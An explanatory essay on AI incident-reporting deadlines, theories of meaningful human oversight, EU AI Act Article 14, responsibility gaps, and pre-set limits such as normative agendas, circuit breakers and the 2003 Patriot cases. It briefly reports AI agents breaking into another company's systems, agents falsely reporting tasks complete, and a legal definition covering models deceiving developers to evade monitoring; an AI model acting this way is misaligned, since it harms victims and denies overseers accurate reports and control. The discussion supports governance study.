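Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the Act's main obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice specifies these deadlines in days. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

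In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose and takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the deadlines in these laws with how long the events described above lasted.

| Event or duty | Time taken or allowed |
|---|---|
| Fastest crashes in the study by Johnson and colleagues | under 0.65 seconds |
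| Pause in E-Mini trading, 2010 | 5 seconds |
| Flash crash, from first sale to lowest E-Mini price | about 13 minutes |
| *California: incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury* | 24 hours |
| Hugging Face, from detecting the intrusion to ending it | 2 days |
| *EU Act and code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure* | 2 days |
| *New York: critical safety incident* | 72 hours |
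| *EU code: serious cybersecurity breach* | 5 days |
| *EU Act and code: a death* | 10 days |
| OpenAI, from the start of the main intrusion to recognising its agents | 12 days |
| *EU Act and code: other serious harm* | 15 days |
| *California: other critical safety incidents* | 15 days |
| Official findings on the flash crash | 147 days |
| Charges against Sarao | almost 5 years |

Even the shortest legal deadline, in California, is more than 100 times as long as the fall in the E-Mini lasted. An incident report can't reasonably be expected to stop the incident it describes, but the deadlines could still serve their purpose, because a report lets officials warn other possible victims and prevent a repeat.

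A more serious weakness is that the deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or of its system's part in it. If all these rules had applied to OpenAI's agents in July, the deadlines would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents. A report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 4 August under California's general rule. OpenAI had told the public before all three dates.

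If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, the same deadlines would have fallen on 30 June, 2 July and 12 July, the first two before the main intrusion began. A law's definition of an incident can therefore matter more than its deadlines. The alert probably would not have counted, because these rules mostly concern harm that has already happened and a near miss may not qualify. Requiring reports of every suspicious alert would catch more near misses, but it would also give regulators too many reports to review carefully, as happens to people who review permission prompts.

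Cascades also make it harder to trace the cause of an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's duties apply where a developer can establish a causal link between its system and the incident. When several systems have interacted, each company may hold only part of the evidence. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses may fall outside the Act's main categories. In the conference example, the funder's system caused the loss, but its logs would show only a correct response to a cancelled trip. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could begin by pooling the information that companies must already provide under the Act.

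### Models used only inside a company

OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a research model it had never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the EU market, so they may not have covered this one.

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, broadly support that reading but leave some room for argument. They exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run its public service might therefore still have duties under the Act. It is harder to argue that the rules cover a research model in a test, even if the test affects another company. The case for a duty to report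 is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion, because OpenAI released that model in July.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe one European duty that begins before release. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Officials then know that a powerful model will soon exist, but not what happens when the company tests it.

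California's law covers more of what developers do internally. It defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a model can qualify before anyone outside the company has access. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Incident reports can also cover unreleased models. New York's law largely follows California's.

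However, California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, such as damage of more than $1 billion. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company does not automatically qualify. The law can therefore cover an internal model without requiring its developer to report everything harmful the model does.

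### Can rules made in advance replace a fast regulator?

Regulators could reply that they do not need to be fast. They can write rules in advance, leave companies and machines to apply them, and use slow investigations to improve them. The pause in E-Mini trading supports this view. An exchange's rule triggered it, but a regulator could require a similar rule. Officials took 147 days to work out what had happened, and this did not prolong the crash.

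The pause worked even though nobody had predicted that a fund would sell 9 per cent of volume or that traders would pass contracts back and forth. The exchange only had to be able to measure the harm, in this case a sharp movement in price, and halt trading. Such a rule can protect people from a cause nobody foresaw if the harm is familiar and someone is measuring it.

A standing rule also failed in unfamiliar conditions that afternoon. Firms had a duty to quote prices continuously, which was meant to keep markets working, and they posted stub quotes to meet it. Once the real buyers had left, ordinary investors sold shares at those quotes for a penny. The exchanges could repair much of the damage by cancelling the trades, but a regulator cannot undo the disclosure of stolen data or of a student's private message.

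When no rule covers a harm, somebody has to notice it and decide what to do, so response time matters again. The EU's authorities have broad powers to investigate and can restrict a model's availability. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only two of which cover enforcing rules on agents. They also note that the AI Act lets the European Commission decide whether to intervene after a serious incident involving a general-purpose model. That flexibility is useful for an unexpected harm if officials learn of it and can identify the company responsible.

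A rule could shorten that delay without anyone having to predict the harm. It might require a developer to suspend a test after certain kinds of alert, pending review by someone outside the testing team. If such a rule had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have suspended the test 11 days before the main intrusion began, although the reviewer might have let it resume. However, under such a rule, a monitoring tool that raised several false alarms a day could keep a test from ever finishing.

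## Conditions for meaningful oversight, and who is responsible

The OpenAI staff on call to deal with the alert of 27 June let the test continue. A person in a position to intervene may still not do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at this only if she meets four conditions.

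### What an overseer needs

A human overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change what the system does or what follows from it. For a factory robot, this might require a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the tool's maker. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that everyone at her workplace ignores.

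She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to act and what to do. She can be ignorant of a great deal as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Some of this knowledge may be social rather than technical. For example, an overseer who did not realise that a student's illness was private would see nothing wrong with the mail agent's message to the funder.

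Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She may lack it if she has barely slept, or if her job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A quick reflex can still count as self-control, as when a worker slams the stop button because a robot is about to hit a colleague.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees an admissions tool may have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct it, but use them to overturn good decisions. Ordinary conflicts of interest also matter. A manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair tool if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

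On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she oversees the system. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An employer can use the conditions to identify what is missing, but cannot use them to prove that oversight is complete.

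A measure that helps with one condition can harm another. If an overseer must file a report whenever she overrules the system, she may pay closer attention because she will have to explain herself. But she may also let a bad output stand because she is not sure she could explain overruling it.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) when governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Having a person in the loop was not enough if she only pressed a button by reflex when a light came on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

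A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually looked for snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its usual photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The group head's agent could fail in the same way if it declined meetings because they came at short notice rather than because they were unimportant. She might be satisfied with it until it declined a meeting with a student in trouble who asked to see her that afternoon.

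Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to the understanding of at least one person involved in its design or use. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes the original wording, "understanding and endorsing by some human person". The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

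Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to several people and machines. Pilots normally defer to aircraft collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he relied reasonably on engineers and inspectors who did their work badly, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

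Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory deliberately leaves vague how much this person must understand. She might only need to know how the system usually behaves, or she might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Kozlovski also argues that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. If a struggling student and a funder both need the group head's one free hour, there may be no single right choice for her agent to track.

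The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Sterz and colleagues assess a particular overseer, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider everyone involved, from lawmakers and designers to operators. Nobody oversees anti-lock brakes during a skid, so no driver meets Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. On the second account, the brakes could still be under meaningful human control, because engineers understood them and they respond to the driver's reason for braking.

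Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for wrong ends, but Sterz and colleagues do not consider an overseer with such ends effective. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions are therefore more useful for predicting whether a particular person will prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is more useful when no overseer could have acted in time and someone needs to find out who set up the system that way.

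### Three people who might be in charge

Three imaginary overseers each lack a different condition for meaningful oversight. A trading supervisor has a working stop button but cannot tell which of her firm's programs is at fault. An auditor understands everything a system does but has no power to change it. A reviewer has both knowledge and power, but her employer pays her by the number of cases she closes, which gives her a reason to rush.

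| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading supervisor | Yes | Depends on the button | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer paid by the case | Yes | Yes, if she takes the time | Yes | Doubtful |

If the supervisor's button stops every program, and her firm has told her to press it when losses pass a set limit, she knows enough to do her job without diagnosing the problem. If the button stops only one program at a time, she has to guess which one to stop, and a wrong guess can add to the damage, as the technicians' repair did at Knight Capital. Under the tracing condition, her firm may still lack meaningful human control if nobody there understands how the programs affect one another, even though the button works.

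The auditor can only watch the harm happen. If a board reliably acted on her reports, she would have some causal power, but only over later decisions. Her employer could not satisfy the tracing condition just by naming her as the responsible person. On Kozlovski's reading, that person must have suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

Suppose the reviewer earns €2 per case, and a proper check takes ten minutes while an unexamined approval takes one. She would earn €12 an hour by checking properly and €120 by approving everything. She might still check properly, but her employer has made it much less likely that her intentions will fit the job. If she approves cases without examining them, she also loses epistemic access, because she no longer knows what is in them.

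The accounts can diverge widely in this reviewer's case. She understands the system, endorses its results and can change them, so a company could argue that it has met the conditions for meaningful human control. A critic could reply that the system should respond to the interests of the people whose cases she decides, not her interest in finishing quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. The four conditions identify the problem more directly.

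*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight work motivating and satisfying could encourage the right intentions, although interface designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest. In this case, her employer could remove much of the conflict by paying her by the hour.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, addresses many of the same issues. Under the 2026 amendment, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

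Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The last column of the table follows the comparison by Sterz and colleagues for Articles 14(4) and 26(2).

| Provision | What it requires | Related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | All four, in principle |
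| 14(2) | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | The purpose of oversight |
| 14(3) | Measures suited to the risks, autonomy and context, either built in by the provider or specified for the deployer | Depends on the measure |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for problems | Epistemic access |
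| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can override its output | Causal power, self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control |
| 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Epistemic access, causal power |
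| 26(1) | The deployer takes measures to ensure it follows the instructions for use | Depends on the instructions |
| 26(2) | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access, causal power |

Sterz and colleagues find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates people's actions rather than their motives. They suggest that the Act's large penalties give companies a reason to comply, but penalising a company would not necessarily change how it pays its reviewers. Article 26(3), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could probably pay reviewers by the case without breaching a specific clause, unless the practice made oversight ineffective.

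Article 14(4) also omits the system's inputs. A bank employee might interpret a credit score correctly and have the authority to overrule it, yet not notice that the system calculated it from another customer's income. Sterz and colleagues find the clause on automation bias out of place because it names one psychological problem but omits others, such as exhaustion. Being aware of the bias is also much easier than resisting it.

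### Does the law require anyone to understand?

Article 14(4) mainly requires providers to give overseers the means to understand a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that its overseers "are enabled" to do what the paragraph lists. Sterz and colleagues also quote the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore supply a clear manual and a good display without anyone at the deployer ever understanding the system.

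The deployer's duty goes further because it covers the overseers themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. But a competent person can still approve a case she has not read. The rule for biometric identification comes closest to requiring actual judgement. Under the statute as it appears in Blue Note Logic's *Article 14*, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though their confirmation does not prove that they looked carefully.

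A court could still take a stricter view because of the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). Sterz and colleagues read it as requiring, at a minimum, that oversight measures be capable of reducing risk. A company whose overseers had all the tools but predictably never used them might fail that standard. European standards bodies are writing detailed technical standards, but following them creates only a presumption that a company has complied, and courts would make the final decision. Article 14 does not yet apply.

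### How well Article 14 fits AI agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the legal duties attached to an agent depend largely on what it does and whom it affects. The group head's mail agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the student whose illness the agent disclosed. If the group head also had the agent rank applicants for a research post, it would become a recruitment system, and Article 14 would apply once the article's obligations take effect.

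Providers of such agents have had little official help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, the AI Act's official help service called its own thinking on them "only preliminary", and the technical standards were unfinished. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

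Baum and colleagues are more hopeful that agents can fit within Article 14. They argue that it can accommodate anticipatory oversight, and they interpret the duty to watch for "unexpected performance" as covering patterns across many actions. Suppose the mail agent declines each meeting for a good reason, but over a week most of the declined meetings are requests from students for supervision. The group head would need to see the whole week to know that anything was wrong.

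Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as one. If it did, an employer that took great care over its agent's instructions might face heavier obligations than one that used the default settings.

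Baum and colleagues think that agents now in use probably cannot be supervised in the way their theory requires. If a high-risk agent cannot be supervised this way, they think organisations should wait before deploying it, but they leave open whether Article 14 legally requires them to wait.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a well-known case against oversight requirements. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restricted fully automated decisions or called for human discretion. He and other critics argue that there is little evidence that people can supervise government algorithms as the policies expect, and that requiring oversight may legitimise flawed tools.

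Suppose a benefits agency's tool flags 1,000 honest claimants for fraud. If the agency's reviewers caught these errors at the same rate as testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they would clear 136 people and confirm the accusation against 864. The agency could truthfully tell all 864 that a person had checked their case. If the law would have banned the tool without that check, the duty of oversight has left them worse off. An organisation that bought such a system because it thought people made too many errors would also be relying on people to catch the system's errors.

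Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which people did catch a system's errors, including *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), about decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. They also describe a way of dividing the work so that people contribute more. The machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, and a person chooses among them unless there is only one, in which case the machine's decision stands. On some tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions.

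These results show that oversight can work, but not that it will work wherever a law requires it. Green proposes first asking for evidence that people can oversee a particular system. This would prevent an organisation from relying on oversight to justify a risky system before it knows whether the overseers can do the job, but it would not necessarily mean abandoning oversight.

An organisation could run such a test by planting known errors among real cases. If a reviewer caught all of 30 planted errors, the organisation could be about 95 per cent confident that she would miss no more than a tenth of similar errors. If she caught all of 60, that limit would fall to about a twentieth. The test would need to keep her workload and pay as normal, and some of the errors should come late in the day. Passing would be good evidence that she can catch familiar errors, but much weaker evidence that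 she would catch kinds nobody had thought to plant.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

When oversight fails, people usually want to know who was responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be no good answer to this question when the machine can learn. People normally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge and control, but the maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to control it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

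Kozlovski describes a hypothetical executive, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. He does not know that the system is biased against Black women. Herbert made the decision but may not have been able to detect the bias, and the system's developers may not have known about it either. It seems wrong to blame him as if he had discriminated deliberately, but equally wrong to tell the applicant that nobody has anything to explain.

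Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability, which makes blame or punishment appropriate, from answerability, which means being able to explain or justify what happened. Herbert may be answerable without being to blame, so an apparent responsibility gap may only be a lack of someone to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether true gaps exist, and Baum and colleagues prefer to treat the main problem as a gap in control. On their view, finding a culprit matters less than building systems with an acceptable level of risk.

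Organisations may also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The university's evening sign-off could put the group head in this position, because her signature is on the message to the journalist even though the agent sent it hours before she signed.

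Kozlovski makes a similar point about the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Those who might have been held responsible included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the lawmakers who had allowed it on the road, and Uber itself. Arbitrarily naming the driver as responsible would not have satisfied the tracing condition.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving human oversight and a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The result suggests that employers cannot give people a sense of responsibility just by putting them in the loop, and that people may need a real choice before they take the role seriously. However, how people feel does not settle whether they are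 responsible.

### Strict moral answerability

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap without creating a crumple zone. They build on co-author Maximilian Kiener's concept of strict moral answerability. "Strict" means what it does in law, where a person can be liable without having intended harm or been careless. On their account, someone who delegates work to an agent must answer for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong.

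Answering, in this sense, means giving reasons to the people entitled to ask for them. If the group head's agent has turned away most of her students, they can demand an explanation even if she cannot reconstruct why it declined each meeting. She might justify the refusals by showing that the other commitments were more urgent, or admit a fault but offer an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she could not reasonably have noticed. She could also show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that guarding against it was not part of her role. If she can do none of these, she may owe the students an apology, and blame may be appropriate.

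The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to making answerability strict. He argues that a person can answer for a harm only if she had a chance, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such chance. Kiener replies that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that kind. The group head could not foresee every message that might expose a confidential draft, but she could prepare for the possibility when she wrote the agent's instructions.

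This leads to the objection that strict answerability blames people for bad luck. If two group heads give their agents equally careful instructions, and an unforeseeable exchange leads one agent to reveal a confidential draft, only that agent's group head has to explain herself.

Baum and colleagues reply that both are answerable for what their agents do, whether or not things go well, and that neither is automatically to blame. The second can explain that her instructions were reasonable and that she could not have anticipated the exchange. They also think that taking on a role involves accepting some luck. This answers the charge of unfair blame well, provided that everyone keeps blame and answerability separate. In practice, people rarely demand an explanation until something has gone wrong, so who faces an investigation still depends on luck. An investigation can itself be a punishment,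 and an employer looking for a culprit may treat a weak explanation as an admission of guilt.

The argument also applies only to people who had a real chance to take precautions. If the university imposed the evening sign-off, it should answer for it, because it could have foreseen that nobody can review 320 messages in an evening. The group head should answer for the instructions she wrote, and the provider for any instruction that the agent received and ignored. Several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm because, as Baum and colleagues argue, one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. This does not settle who has to pay compensation.

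Baum and colleagues' account covers one person supervising her own agents. They leave cases where the supervisor is an organisation, or where there are several owners, to later work. The account therefore does not yet establish who should answer to the academic who lost her travel grant in a cascade.

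## Limits and automatic stops set before the system acts

In the conference example, the academic lost her travel grant 15 seconds after her agent declined the invitation. Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, so any protection had to be in place beforehand. A person can give an agent instructions, limit what it can do, or set rules that stop it automatically.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that anyone who delegates work to an agent should write a "normative agenda". This is an explicit statement of the conditions under which the agent works, in a form that the agent can follow and that its user can later check and revise. They expect most agendas to have four kinds of content. For the group head's mail agent, it might include the following:

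| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Deal with routine mail promptly, but put students before publicity |
| Authorisation boundaries | Schedule meetings and send routine replies, but never accept a contract |
| Considerations | Students need supervision, illness is private, and unpublished work is confidential |
| Escalation triggers | Ask before answering a journalist, or when unsure whether something is confidential |

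The agent needs the considerations for cases that the rules do not settle. Many of them come from the group head's existing roles. She owes her students time because she supervises them, and the university's confidentiality rules apply to her because she works there. Where her roles conflict, as when a student and the funder both need her time, the agenda should specify which comes first.

A person who sets rules for an agent in advance cannot foresee every exception. She might let it decline unsolicited media requests, then receive one from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues doubt that a longer list of rules would solve this, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. They want the agenda to record reasons as well as rules.

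An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the agent responsive to the reasons in the agenda. The agent's own software can block certain tools regardless of the model's output, and controls outside the agent can restrict its network access or hand a task back to a person. These methods differ in strength. The group head relies on the agent's obedience if she tells it not to forward manuscripts, but not if she removes its access to the folder.

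Baum and colleagues describe oversight as a repeating cycle of specification, action and inspection. The group head writes the agenda, perhaps trying out a draft on simulated mail. The agent works under it, and afterwards she reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people in a month, each time because a colleague had a good reason to ask. She might have approved each message and still be alarmed that six people now have the manuscript. She may not have known that she wanted a limit on the total until she saw the pattern.

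All this takes time, and a busy person may do it badly. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. They argue that their framework at least makes the pretence easier to recognise. One check is to change an instruction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Another is to look at how often the agenda has been revised. If it has gone a year without changes, it may not have needed any, but more likely nobody has been reading the logs.

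### Four ways an agenda can fail

In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or wrong for the job. If the group head forgets to mention supervision, the agent may keep turning students away because their requests arrive at short notice.

A translation failure occurs when the agenda is sound but the software cannot pass it on in a usable form. For example, the person setting the agenda might write that illness is confidential unless someone is in danger, and the software might reduce this to a list of forbidden words, losing the exception. The same failure occurs if she revises the agenda on Monday and the agent is still using the old version on Friday.

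In a compliance failure, the agent has the agenda but does not act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic told its vending machine agent to make a profit, but the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. Baum and colleagues also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which some working agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state showed otherwise, which someone reading only the reports would have missed.

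Inspection fails when nobody effectively compares the agent's actions with the agenda. The group head may skip the comparison, or the provider may make it impossible by giving her a million machine-readable justifications.

Baum and colleagues hold the user responsible for a poor agenda or careless inspection, and the provider responsible for failures of translation and compliance. Finding out which failure occurred is useful because rewriting the instructions will not help if the agent does not follow them.

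### Safety envelopes that change with conditions

Manheim compares two ways of limiting a system whose individual decisions nobody can check. One is a provable limit, such as the safe distances for self-driving cars. The other is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A circuit breaker requires no understanding of how the system works, but it gives much less assurance than a provable limit. Manheim points out that financial markets have circuit breakers and still suffer from "momentum ignition", in which a trading program sets off a price movement that it can profit from.

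He proposes a compromise called a dynamic safety envelope. Software monitors conditions and sets the limits within which the system may act. People review and adjust those limits, so they have to keep up with changes in the surroundings, which are usually much slower than the system's decisions.

His example is a system that automatically bans accounts for spreading propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker could create fake accounts to teach it to ban innocent people of the attacker's choosing. Under a dynamic envelope, a statistical test would check for sudden changes in how the suspected accounts behaved. If it detected one, the system could stop, or leave the new data out of its training until someone had reviewed it. The envelope could also prevent the system from suspending certain types of account without human approval.

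Manheim calls this a stopgap, and in 2018 he knew of no system that worked this way. The method depends on detecting the change, and an attacker who altered the accounts' behaviour a little each week might never trigger the test. A test sensitive enough to catch him might interrupt the system constantly. The idea still fits well with Baum and colleagues' agenda, whose escalation triggers can include unfamiliar situations and gradual drift.

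### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In both cases, people had approved the rules in advance and someone was on duty to intervene.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. On 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

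Several other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado did not answer the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because of a power failure its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the airspace. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

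The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it if they had waited. In an Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. Either way, the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, so having a human in the loop added little protection.

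The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained that the rules suited the conditions poorly because the Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks. In about 30 days of fighting, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. At that volume, a system that led to an attack on just one friendly flight in 20,000 would hit about two aircraft. American batteries did hit two, which Hawley calculates was 18 per cent of their 11 engagements.

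In Baum and colleagues' terms, the broad criteria were a specification failure. There was also a failure to act on what inspection had found. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but that the operators' training did not cover this.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, apparently so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired.

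On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The official summary, quoted in part by a press report in the AI Incident Database, also says that the battery and its headquarters mistook the jet for a missile. The quoted part does not mention the launchers.

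By Hawley's account, this was close to a translation failure, because the commanders wanted a pause for human judgement but the equipment treated the end of standby as permission to fire. An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, because the board knew what the target was and the officer probably did not.

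The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the system engaged all nine enemy missiles and none caused damage or casualties. The automatic procedures had worked against the threat the Army designed them for. A dynamic envelope might have allowed automatic fire during a heavy missile attack and required authorisation when most of the objects in the sky were friendly. A false missile track could still have made an attack seem to be under way.

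### Stops that work without a person

Simpler limits can reduce the damage from a mistake without anyone having to recognise it:

| Limit | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Caps the total at risk, such as the value of shares a program may hold | Harm that has nothing to do with the total |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a given time | One very harmful action |
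| Staged release | Starts with a small share of cases and expands if nothing goes wrong | Rare or slow-acting faults |
| Undo period | Leaves time to reverse an action before it becomes final | Faults that nobody notices in time |
| Circuit breaker | Halts the system when a measurement crosses a limit | Harm that nobody measures |

Software that enforced Knight Capital's account limit would have stopped its faulty trading almost at once. It also matters which quantity is limited. If a company lets an agent spend up to €1,000 per purchase, the agent can spend €9,000 in ten purchases of €900, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

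Staged release works well for common faults. Suppose an agent has to write to 10,000 customers and the company sends only the first 100 letters, chosen at random, then waits for complaints. If one letter in 50 contains a serious error, the first batch has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If the error affects only one letter in 1,000, the chance is less than 10 per cent. The company must also wait long enough for customers to read the letters and complain.

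Automatic stops can themselves cause problems. After the flash crash, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares and funds. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds.

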